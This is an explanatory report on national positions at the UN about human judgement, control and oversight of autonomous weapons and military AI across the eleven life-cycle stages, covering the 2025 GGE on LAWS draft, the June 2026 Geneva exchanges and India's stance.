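# Human judgement and oversight of lethal force across the AI life cycle: the national positions put to the UN

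## The weapons, the stages and the words in dispute

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and have since begun to discuss military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) more broadly there. Nearly all agree that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, and many add that this must hold throughout a system's life, from first specification to disposal. They disagree about what a person must be able to do, and when. Some governments consider it enough for a commander to set tight limits before launch, while others want someone to watch each attack and have the means to stop it.

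### What makes a weapon autonomous

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, gives the clearest account of how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, radio emissions or something similar. The weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target. The user does not choose the specific target and probably will not know what it will be, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

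Landmines and some guns that shoot down incoming missiles work this way without AI. An aircraft that merely steers itself is not autonomous in this sense, nor is a missile that locks on to a target someone has already designated.

Specialists call three steps the critical functions: identifying (recognising objects as possible targets), selecting (settling on one of them) and engaging (applying force to it). States have long disagreed about whether a weapon must perform all three for the UN talks to cover it. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted to require all three. Those governments feared that without "identify" the talks would take in ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland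 and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word might narrow the talks too far. Bruun and colleagues think the dispute is really about how many weapons a future agreement would cover, which seems right.

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) kept all three functions in its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025). A weapon can still fall under that draft's characterisation if a person set its target parameters or if its users could employ it without killing anyone. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the Group's work, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the characterisation in the final version depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He also distinguished missions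 in which planners pick out a particular enemy formation from those in which they name a class of targets and leave the system to find members of it. Naming a class does not take a weapon outside the characterisation.

A loitering munition shows the difference. It is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an air force sends one to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. The munition carries a library of radar signals, searches a patch of ground for two hours, and dives on the source of the first signal that matches. It is an autonomous weapon because the commander chose a class of target, enemy air-defence radars, but not the specific radar to hit. If the commander had located one radar and sent the munition to that spot, it would probably not count as an autonomous weapon.

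This munition's target is conventional for an autonomous weapon. The ICRC notes that armed forces already use such weapons against military radars, missiles and warships, mostly in places without civilians and almost always with an operator supervising in real time. The munition's mobility is less conventional, since many current systems stay fixed in place. The ICRC counts the spread of "offensive" systems such as loitering munitions among the trends that could erode existing limits.

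A decision-support system, by contrast, analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a person who decides. It might analyse satellite images and intercepted signals and report a probable radar at a given grid reference. An officer then examines the evidence and orders a strike. The ICRC leaves such tools out of its definition because a person selects the target. This distinction is clear in principle but becomes less clear when the officer approves each recommendation within seconds.

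### What the law asks a person to decide

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, supplies the content of these decisions, mainly through three rules.

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
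- Precautions: those who plan or decide upon an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

The radar-hunting munition handles distinction fairly well because a military radar is a military objective "by nature", meaning that its status does not depend on how it is being used at the time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts this with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Mistakes are still possible, since a carelessly built signal library might match a civilian radar.

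Proportionality is much harder to assess. A mobile radar that stood in an empty field at launch may be parked beside an apartment block ninety minutes later, and a library of radar signals has no information about nearby buildings. A person can then call off the attack only if they learn of the change and can still communicate with the munition.

The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. It also argues that the attack begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a human can make an assessment, though it acknowledges that lawyers differ on this. Commanders can make such a judgement only by tightly limiting what the weapon may hit, where, and for how long.

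### Eleven stages

Governments use the "life cycle" of military AI to mean a list of stages that recurs in General Assembly documents. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), the Secretary-General's summary of governments' views, lists eleven: pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. The list is not chronological, since it puts procurement after use. It also doesn't define the stages, and "use" and "operation" plainly overlap.

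For a meeting on military AI in June 2026, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) split the stages across three sessions and wrote questions for each. Its agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), gives some idea of which issues belong to which stage: choices about data in the early stages, operators and override mechanisms at deployment and use, and withdrawal from service at the end. For the loitering munition, the stages divide roughly as follows.

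| Stage | What a person can decide | The radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-design | Whether to seek such a system, and for what task | Staff officers ask for a weapon that hunts radars without risking a pilot |
| Design | Which functions to automate, and where people can intervene | Engineers include or omit a radio link for aborting the attack |
| Development | Which data and software to use | Analysts choose the signals that go into the library |
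| Evaluation | What performance is good enough | Officials set the tolerable rate of false matches |
| Testing | Under what conditions to try the system | Testers add civilian radars and jamming to the range, or do not |
| Deployment | Where to send it, with which units and under what orders | Commanders assign it to open desert or to a front full of towns |
| Use | Whether to attack, within what limits, and whether to stop | A commander sets the search area and time; an operator with a link can abort |
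| Sale | Who may have it | An exporting government approves or refuses a buyer |
| Procurement | What to demand of the maker, and whether to buy | The buyer insists on an abort link and sees the test results |
| Operation | Whether to update, restrict or suspend it in service | Technicians revise the library when the enemy changes its radars |
| Decommissioning | When and how to retire it | The air force dismantles the munitions and wipes their software |

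The stage of use is the only one at which someone decides about a particular attack, knowing its circumstances. At every other stage, people decide about types of signal, terrain or customer. But the early choices determine what people can do later. If the engineers leave out the radio link, for example, no commander can abort an attack. Procurement is an important stage because buyers can still make demands. A SIPRI briefing on the UNODA (2026) page for the weapons talks describes it as the phase at which militaries conduct legal reviews, carry out assurance and specify how people and machines will interact.

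The list of eleven stages does not include "review", although governments often speak as if it were a stage. The word covers two activities. The first is legal review, in which a state's lawyers check a new weapon before the state fields it, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties. The GGE on LAWS draft places this check in the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon, so it spans several of the stages. The second is examination after use, and the same draft calls for internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. For the munition, lawyers would read the test results before the purchase, and investigators would compare the flight log with the crater after its use.

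### Judgement, control and oversight

Delegates constantly use the words "judgement", "control" and "oversight", but UN texts define none of them. As a working distinction, judgement is a person's own assessment of whether and when force may lawfully be used, and against what. Control is a person's power to limit, steer or stop what a weapon does. Oversight is the supervision and review of a system, before, during or after its use, by people who can step in.

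A person can exercise judgement over a weapon while having little control over it, or have control with little basis for judgement. A commander might study the search area with care, conclude that no civilians are near, and launch a munition that has no radio link. The commander has exercised judgement, but after launch the only remaining control is the limits set beforehand. Another munition might have a working abort button, but its operator's screen shows only a dot and a signal strength. That operator has control but almost no information on which to base a judgement. Bruun and colleagues report that during 2025 most states in the weapons talks welcomed wording that included both terms because the two serve different functions.

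Oversight is a looser term, and it can apply to people who did not choose a target. A duty officer who monitors six munitions at once exercises oversight, and so does an inspector who reads the logs a week later and suspends the weapon from service.

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 shows how far negotiators got without definitions. It says states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise formula, through a list of measures. Several of these limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, all of which a commander can fix before launch. Another is that users can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it has a self-destruct or similar mechanism. Because of the "and/or", a munition that nobody can recall but that destroys itself after two hours would satisfy that measure. The draft does not use the word "oversight",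 which belongs more to the wider talks on military AI, where UNODA put "accountability and oversight mechanisms" on the agenda for June 2026.

In their 2025 submissions to the United Nations, several governments relied on "context-appropriate human control and judgment" or "meaningful human control", while others objected that these concepts were insufficiently defined. One view was that "meaningful human control" could hamper legitimate research. Vague wording is also useful to diplomats, because governments that disagree about whether anyone must be able to stop a munition in flight can still accept the same sentence.

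### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Support has grown for what negotiators call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and limit all others. Switzerland's delegate describes it as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others" in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session.

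The December 2025 draft would prohibit weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would regulate everything else, with rules that include limits on targets, time and area, as well as testing, training and legal review.

One objection is that banning weapons that are already unlawful adds little to existing law. The ICRC partly shares this concern, though it supported the draft report of July 2026 as a basis for negotiation. It asked for the text to go beyond existing law by also banning autonomous weapons that target people and by limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

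Almost any version of the scheme, including the ICRC's, would regulate the radar-hunting munition rather than prohibit it. It would be prohibited if its users could not predict what it would strike, for instance because its software kept learning in flight and changed the profile it uses to recognise a radar. Otherwise, the dispute is about the conditions for using it lawfully, above all what a human must be able to do once it is in the air.

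### Two UN tracks, one argument

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The Group of Governmental Experts has led the work since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an "instrument" without prejudging whether it would be legally binding. The Group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In November the CCW's Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because of opposition from the United States and Russia, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

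The General Assembly, to which all 193 UN members belong, deals with military AI more widely, including intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber defence, command and control, and decision support. It decides by vote, so a few objectors cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions on these matters do not bind states as a treaty would. In December 2024 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", which led to the United Nations report of June 2025. Thirty-one member states sent submissions, whereas a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier drew 73. Bruun and colleagues infer from this that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons than on the rest of military AI. The Assembly then called the three-day informal exchanges of June 2026. Although the CCW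 also deals with autonomous weapons, the Assembly passes resolutions on them and hosted two days of consultations on them in New York in May 2025.

Governments keep raising human control in the talks on both autonomous weapons and military AI. Several told the Secretary-General that any discussion of military AI should include autonomous weapons, despite the terms of the request. In June 2026, UNODA asked delegates how the weapons talks on human control and judgement inform policy on the deployment and use of AI. The overlap is hard to avoid because the same legal duties apply to a person who launches an autonomous weapon and a person who acts on a machine's advice.

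The same person may use the planning software and launch the weapon. Suppose the software ranks districts by the likelihood that they contain an enemy radar and recommends a search area, and the commander accepts the recommendation and launches the munition. The planning software falls under the General Assembly's track, and the munition under the CCW's. A government may argue that the commander's decision before launch supplied all the human judgement the law requires. The strength of that argument depends partly on how much of the decision came from the software.

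## The June 2026 UN exchanges on military AI

Governments met in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 under the General Assembly's track. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the meeting the first gathering on military AI under UN auspices. They discussed the whole AI life cycle, from pre-design to decommissioning, but did not agree on any rules or on the forum in which to write them.

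### From a first resolution to a three-day meeting

The Netherlands and South Korea started the process in 2024, when they took the subject of responsible military AI to the First Committee, the General Assembly committee on disarmament and international security, where every member state has a seat. They had already hosted summits on the subject outside the UN. In *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024), the Government of the Netherlands cited the question of whether people can trust AI with life-and-death decisions as one reason for raising the subject at the UN. More than 60 delegations co-sponsored the draft resolution, according to the United Nations account of the debate. The committee adopted it on 6 November 2024 and the full Assembly on 24 December, as resolution 79/239.

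In that resolution, the Assembly also affirmed that international law, including international humanitarian law and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, in addition to asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. It qualified the affirmation by saying that the law applies "to matters governed by it". A government can accept that wording and still maintain that no rule of international law governs, for example, the choice of radar signals for a munition's library.

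UNODA wrote to governments on 12 February 2025 and printed the replies that arrived by 11 April. The resulting United Nations report, A/80/78, is 151 pages long. About a dozen pages are the Secretary-General's own text, and the rest are annexes. The first annex contains the views of 31 member states and the European Union. China, India, Israel, Russia, France and the United Kingdom sent submissions, but the United States did not. Egypt was the only African state to reply. The second annex contains submissions from other bodies, including one from a company, Microsoft.

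The annexes are more useful than the summary for comparing national positions, because the summary almost never names the States that hold a view. It attributes opinions to "several States" or "other States", so only the submissions show who objected to "meaningful human control". Positions are also more mixed in the submissions than in the summary. Argentina, for example, wanted a guarantee of "significant human control" and a clear line between lethal and non-lethal uses, but in the same list it warned against general or premature regulation of defensive technologies.

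António Guterres, then Secretary-General, went further than most of the governments he was summarising. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He described the affirmation about international law as an important baseline but said questions remained open about how the law applies. He recommended that the Assembly take concrete steps towards a dedicated process to deal comprehensively with military AI.

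Governments allotted three days to the exchanges. In *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, describes the negotiations of autumn 2025. Several delegations asked the sponsors exactly what they would be agreeing to. Few liked a suggestion to hold a series of webinars. The sponsors settled on the word "exchanges" because it was broad enough for most delegations. Some delegations also wanted confirmation that the meeting would not prejudge their future positions, and one wanted it to have no official status.

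The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

The United States opposed the 2025 resolution after supporting a similar one in 2024, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. Its delegation said the new resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. This is an objection to the UN making the rules, and a government could hold it while having demanding rules of its own about human judgement.

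Many of the 167 governments may have supported the proposal because it asked for little more than discussion of military AI. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems, demanding that "human control and oversight" be maintained over those systems. It passed by only 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and France and the United Kingdom joined Russia and the United States in voting against. The comparison is rough, because nuclear resolutions divide governments for many reasons besides AI.

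### What an informal exchange can produce

Under the terms of resolution 80/58, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reproduces on its page for the meeting, the meeting was to be open to all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, academics, civil society and industry. Its subject was the Secretary-General's report, including the proposals for rules and next steps. Afterwards UNODA was to give the First Committee "a written factual summary".

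Those terms did not call for a negotiated text. The delegates in Geneva could not adopt a rule, agree on a definition of human judgement or set up a successor to their meeting, which only the Assembly could do. The UN does not usually broadcast informal consultations, and Ong warned beforehand that this one might be only an unrecorded discussion. Much of what outsiders know about it therefore comes from people who attended and from papers governments chose to submit.

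The informal format of the June exchanges let governments float proposals without committing themselves, hear from engineers and lawyers, and find out who would support a follow-up. Ong observes that, despite their informality, the exchanges were the most formal UN process on military AI so far. But they put no pressure on states to reconcile conflicting positions, unlike the autonomous-weapons talks, where a state that prefers "judgement" and a state that prefers "control" have to agree on wording.

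Ong also argued that defence officials needed to attend, because diplomats and lawyers cannot credibly describe how armed forces will use AI. She thought major defence conferences might do better if the UN meeting disappointed. Such conferences would probably make it easier to cooperate on testing. But they would also favour like-minded defence establishments that want to adopt the technology quickly, which makes them a poor place to argue about whether some uses should be off limits.

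### The life cycle in three sessions

UNODA devoted three of the meeting's thirteen sessions to the life cycle. At ninety minutes per session, that averages about twenty-five minutes for each of the eleven stages, including the invited speakers' time.

Session 4, on the first afternoon, covered pre-design, design, development, evaluation and testing, with an emphasis on how the quality, representativeness and security of data affect what a system later does. UNODA asked which safeguards might keep design choices from having unforeseen consequences, what role private companies should play, which tests armed forces currently use and where those tests fall short. Michael Karimian of Microsoft was one of the two opening speakers.

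Session 5, the next morning, covered deployment and use, including decision-support systems and the use of force. The questions were how governments understand the role of human operators and what supervision, override mechanisms or "decision-validation processes" are necessary. UNODA singled out time-sensitive decisions as ones where human judgement is especially critical. The opening speakers were Heidi Kandiel, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Ingvild Bode, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark.

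Session 6 covered sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. UNODA asked what a state needs to know to buy well, how to prevent illegal transfers, and what should lead a state to withdraw a system from service. It also asked how states check that a system still complies with the law throughout its operational life, and how legal reviews of new weapons bear on this. Such checks are harder for AI than for artillery because an AI system can change after its review. If technicians update the munition's signal library after lawyers have approved the weapon, the version in use is no longer quite the one they reviewed.

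The questions about operators, supervision and overrides were all in session 5. UNODA's questions on the early stages covered data, tests and legal compliance, and did not mention human judgement by name. This division fits the view that judgement is something a commander or operator exercises when using a weapon. It fits less well with India's claim, in its statement of 15 June, that human judgement must run through the whole life cycle.

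Governments had already answered some of these questions in their 2025 submissions. They recommended training data that allows full compliance with international law, clear operational boundaries, and testing throughout the life cycle for the early stages. They wanted personnel trained well enough to work with AI safely during use, and a secure way to disable the system at retirement. Several stressed legal reviews. These measures are sensible, but they mostly make a system reliable, and a thoroughly tested munition with well-trained operators might still have no abort link.

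The discussion in Geneva seems to have centred on speed. Klare reports that many participants, from governments and elsewhere, said military AI speeds up combat decisions, leaving less time for informed human judgement, and increases the scope for errors and malfunctions. They linked this to unintended escalation and unnecessary civilian deaths. Many participants also insisted that humans, never machines, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

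Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta give a similar account from a civil society perspective in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*. They write that much of the legal discussion concerned whether AI helps or hinders compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Delegates also discussed "meaningful human control", the "human in the loop" (a person who must approve an action before it happens), bias and system errors. Neither account includes any delegation's answer on procurement, withdrawal from service or disposal. Apparently, the stages furthest from the battlefield drew less attention, or observers recorded less of what was said about them.

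### Who came and who stayed away

Many governments, from all regions, took part. The United States did not attend, and Joris and colleagues report that Israel and most of the big technology companies that work for armed forces did not actively participate.

Klare reports that participants heard about automatic targeting systems such as the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. The United States was best placed to explain how much its officers examined before approving those targets, but it was absent, so participants could not ask.

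Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* connects the absence with Washington's argument that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty. It says the current US administration would almost certainly stay out of any new UN process on military AI, but suggests that such a process could still be called universal as long as every state may take part. That definition is workable, but less reassuring if the purpose is to change how the most advanced armed forces behave.

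Russia had also voted against holding the meeting, but it attended and submitted a working paper. Klare described its representative as "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures. Russia left room for dialogue but, according to Just Security, said it must rest on consensus, include everyone and engage all the big powers. It denounced the responsible-AI summits, to which it had not been invited, as a narrow group's attempt to impose ready-made solutions.

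China had voted for the resolution and supported a new UN process. It used the occasion to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. Just Security expects China to be cautious in practice about anything that would constrain its military advantages. This is a plausible guess about China's motives.

In an hour-long session on possible rules, participants discussed options ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to simple exchanges of information. One of the milder options was a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. Such a pledge could still be very demanding, since on a broad reading it would cover the software that recommends a search area as well as the munition that searches it. The participants reached no consensus, but they largely agreed that the discussions should continue.

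### The dispute over forums

Just Security judged that the meeting was mainly about where to hold further talks. Most states wanted a new, universal process at the UN, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice ("open-ended" in UN usage means that any member state may join). The table compares it with the alternatives that governments raised in their 2025 submissions or in June 2026.

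| Forum | Who belongs | How it decides | Support and objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New open-ended working group | All UN members | Still to be settled | Many states favoured it in June; the United States would almost certainly stay away |
| UN Disarmament Commission | All UN members | Consensus | Russia proposed it; US opposition kept it from meeting formally in 2026 |
| Group of Governmental Experts under the CCW | The CCW's 128 parties; others may attend | Consensus | Some states called it the best forum in 2025; others thought its mandate and membership too narrow |
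| Conference on Disarmament | 65 states | Consensus | One suggestion in 2025 was to discuss AI there, particularly in relation to nuclear weapons |

The decision rules explain much of the support and many of the objections. The CCW works by consensus, so governments can block wording on human control that they dislike. This is why several major military powers want to keep the autonomous-weapons talks there, as Just Security notes.

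Russia proposed taking military AI to the Disarmament Commission, which it argued could agree on practical guiding principles. The Commission is open to every UN member, deliberates and makes recommendations, and Russia would have a veto there. But earlier in 2026 the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies, so the Commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. Just Security calls the Russian proposal perhaps mischievous.

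The sponsors could also offer a consensus rule in a new working group. Just Security suggests that this might make Russia and the United States more willing to engage, since either could block an outcome it found unacceptable. But those two governments are also the most likely to block a rule on human control, which would be a serious drawback for the governments that most want one. Several supporters of a working group had more modest aims in any case, and wanted it to concentrate on topics such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Neither topic would settle whether someone must be able to call off an attack.

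The choice was harder because the First Committee meets in October, before the CCW's Review Conference was due to decide the future of the autonomous-weapons talks on 16–20 November. Many states wanted to know that result before committing to another process. Diplomats were also tired after recent UN working groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons. At the closing stage of the June meeting, South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that governments use the following months to consider what the Assembly should do.

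### Human rights law and companies

Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, thought the official sessions had left out too much. Most delegations affirmed that human rights law applies to military AI but then returned to international humanitarian law. Rights such as privacy and freedom of expression came up only in passing.

International humanitarian law mainly regulates the conduct of armed conflict, but engineers may design a system and collect its data in peacetime, in a country that is not at war. Joris and colleagues argue that human rights law governs much of this earlier part of the life cycle. Their examples include mass surveillance to build training data and the registration of people's biometric details to fill target lists. Both engage the rights to privacy and non-discrimination, whether or not an armed force uses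 the resulting system in a war. They say delegates in June mostly treated such data as a neutral technical input.

Their other complaint is about the companies that supply cloud computing, underlying AI models, decision-support software and maintenance. The official sessions paid little attention to governments' duty to regulate these suppliers, for instance by writing human rights requirements into procurement contracts. Delegates also said little about the companies' own responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

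UNODA's agenda gives some reason to narrow both complaints. The introductions to sessions 4 and 5 mentioned human rights law, and one of the questions for session 4 was about the private sector. Speakers from Microsoft, the Turkish defence firm HAVELSAN and the Indian drone maker ideaForge addressed the meeting as experts. But Joris and colleagues wanted a discussion of companies' obligations, and on that their criticism seems to hold. They suggest one cause is that a disarmament office convened the meeting and most of the invited speakers on the law were specialists in humanitarian law.

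The closest governments have come to answering the criticism was in their 2025 submissions, before it was made. Their priorities for future dialogue included national regulation to make private companies comply with international law, which acknowledges the problem but leaves the remedy to individual states.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research body that does not negotiate for states, has since taken up the point about industry. In October 2026 its director, Robin Geiss, announced work on "practical, voluntary guidelines" for companies, consistent with international law and human rights, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Geiss said that companies' design and development decisions determine whether military AI is reliable, predictable and able to operate lawfully. The guidelines would not be binding, unlike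 the obligations that Joris and colleagues have in mind. But the institute has an advantage over the June meeting in that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, have given money to its new centre on AI, peace and security, which opened in Geneva on the meeting's last day.

### What the General Assembly did in autumn 2026

The Netherlands and South Korea submitted another resolution to the First Committee and won adoption for the third year running, as the Korean Culture and Information Service reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The report is dated 2 November, and the full Assembly voted in December in both previous years, so the adoption was almost certainly the committee's.

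The Korean service lists "structured dialogue" among the key terms for the resolution. The phrase suggests something more regular than a single three-day meeting. It is also more cautious than "open-ended working group", the format many governments had wanted in June, and does not by itself indicate a mandate to negotiate rules.

The committee acted without knowing the outcome of the CCW's Review Conference, where the parties later agreed only to hold more talks on autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

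## India: human judgement at every stage, but not constant control

India co-sponsored the June 2026 exchanges. On the first day, its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that human judgement and oversight must continue "throughout the AI lifecycle" and that accountability for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. In the autonomous-weapons talks, where governments have to comment on exact wording, Indian diplomats have asked for less than Singh's words might suggest. They have argued that a state can exercise the necessary judgement entirely before launch, and they want new international rules to cover how states use these weapons but not their design or development.

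Indian officials often repeat the general principle, which does not specify who has to judge or when. In February 2026 Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament that human judgement and oversight were essential for complying with humanitarian law, according to News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India's commitment to responsible use* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports a similar appeal in November by Harish Parvathaneni, the country's permanent representative in New York.

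### Judgement in place of control

In March 2025 India asked the Group of Governmental Experts to delete "human control" from the draft text and keep only "human judgement". India argued in its *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025) that the Group had reached no consensus on human control and that software, like people, can exercise control. It also argued that judgement already contains control, because any control, even by a machine, ultimately comes from human thinking. It admitted that both words were subjective and that it was unclear how to quantify them.

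This argument has some merit. A timer that destroys the radar-hunting munition after two hours is a kind of control, and a person had to choose the two-hour limit. But a text that mentioned only judgement would not help a commander who rightly concludes, while the munition is in flight, that the attack has become unlawful but has no radio link to call it off. India also sometimes uses the word "control" itself. According to News On AIR, Misri said that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control.

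By September 2025 India had softened its position. In a statement on the chair's text, India (2025) said it was "not entirely opposed" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It pointed out that the Group had accepted the two terms separately, "human judgement" in its 2019 report and "control" in its 2023 report, and warned that joining them could lead to misreadings. It wanted the Group to agree on an interpretation first, and proposed that the phrase "does not imply continuous human involvement during system operation" and that states should be able to satisfy it through "prior decisions at design, programming, and mission-planning stages".

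Few dispute that human involvement need not be continuous. According to a United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, Ireland, one of the governments most worried about weak wording, proposed a sentence saying that constant direct control is unnecessary. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots accepted this too. The disagreement is over whether decisions made beforehand can be enough. Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, so that one decision before activation could not substitute for judgement indefinitely.

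India also asked the Group what "context" means, and suggested that it could include the complexity of the environment, the type of mission, the characteristics of the target and the capabilities of the weapon. The question is reasonable, since a search over empty desert and one over a town presumably call for different amounts of human involvement. India did not say how any of these factors should change the amount of involvement.

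### When India counts a weapon as fully autonomous

India would apply new rules to fewer weapons than many governments want. In March 2025 India told the Group that a weapon is fully autonomous only if people are completely out of the loop while it identifies, selects and engages a target. If someone is in the loop, or on the loop (watching, with the power to intervene), during even one of those functions, the new rules would not cover the weapon.

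This definition helps explain why India puts so much weight on decisions made in advance. If the rules cover a weapon only when nobody approves or supervises what it does, any human judgement about its attacks has to come before launch.

States could also easily evade the definition. An air force could put one poorly informed operator in charge of several munitions and declare that a human is on the loop. India has not proposed a standard for the quality of supervision. In March 2026 it did welcome distinguishing nominal from substantive human input, according to a United Nations transcript. That distinction would work well for supervision, but India was discussing the parameters that a person sets for a target.

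Under the draft before the Group in March 2026, a weapon could count as autonomous even if a human had set those parameters. India worried that this might cover "fire and forget" missiles, which find their own way to a target that someone has chosen. It proposed that if setting the parameters amounts to fixing the target, the weapon has no real autonomy, except perhaps in tracking. But if the person provides only conditions, and the weapon finds an object and determines whether it meets them, India thought the rules should cover the weapon. South Korea's delegate similarly asked whether setting parameters meant setting conditions or picking targets.

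This test is more useful than the one about loops because it depends on who chooses the target. The radar-hunting munition clearly meets it, since a library of radar signals is a set of conditions. The test is also close to the chair's distinction of 4 September 2026 between a class of targets and a particular formation.

India resisted adding a test of timing. At the final session some delegations wanted to exclude a weapon only if its users had determined both the specific target and the moment of engagement. China's delegate objected that since the First World War there have been weapons set off by something other than their operators, who therefore cannot know the moment in advance. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate cited India for this idea. Japan's delegate credited India and Singapore with pointing out that later paragraphs already dealt with the circumstances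 of an attack.

India did not get everything it wanted in the characterisation. In 2025 it had supported calls from Israel, China and Singapore for a definition that referred to a weapon's design. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair said the Group had considered proposals based on designers' intentions and had not adopted them. India chose not to block the final wording, although the consensus rule allowed it to.

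### Rules for use and not for design

India's main legal argument is that humanitarian law regulates conduct in armed conflict. In March 2025 India said that the law's prohibitions apply to the effects of using a weapon, not to its development "unless specifically constrained by legal instruments or treaties". It therefore concluded that the instrument should cover only operational use. It added that duties on design would be legally uncertain and hard to meet, and would stigmatise technology, stall innovation and hamper research.

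India concedes a lot by making an exception for treaties. The Group's task was to draft elements of a possible instrument, and governments could decide that this instrument should constrain development. India's argument shows that humanitarian law does not usually regulate development, but this doesn't rule out a new agreement that would.

IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a paper from a defence think tank in New Delhi, supports the official view by comparing autonomous weapons to blinding lasers. A CCW protocol bans laser weapons meant to blind people but does not restrict lasers or smart optics in general. The paper argues that autonomous weapons should likewise not be condemned for the technology inside them. The comparison only partly helps India, because the protocol covers laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States pointed out in March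 2026 that design is a key element in the definitions of several CCW protocols, including this one. Governments have therefore already regulated a weapon by its design without restricting the underlying technology.

Access for developing countries is another reason, and Indian diplomats raise it in nearly every forum. Singh told the June meeting that any future rules should ensure "equitable access" to AI and should not entrench technological divides. In the weapons talks in March 2026, India asked for a sentence protecting peaceful uses of autonomous technology and offered two that the Group had accepted in earlier reports. Under one of them, from 2019, states should not restrict research solely because others could use the results in weapons. This is a fair concern about image-recognition software, which farmers and hospitals may also want, but it has little bearing on whether a munition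 should have an abort link.

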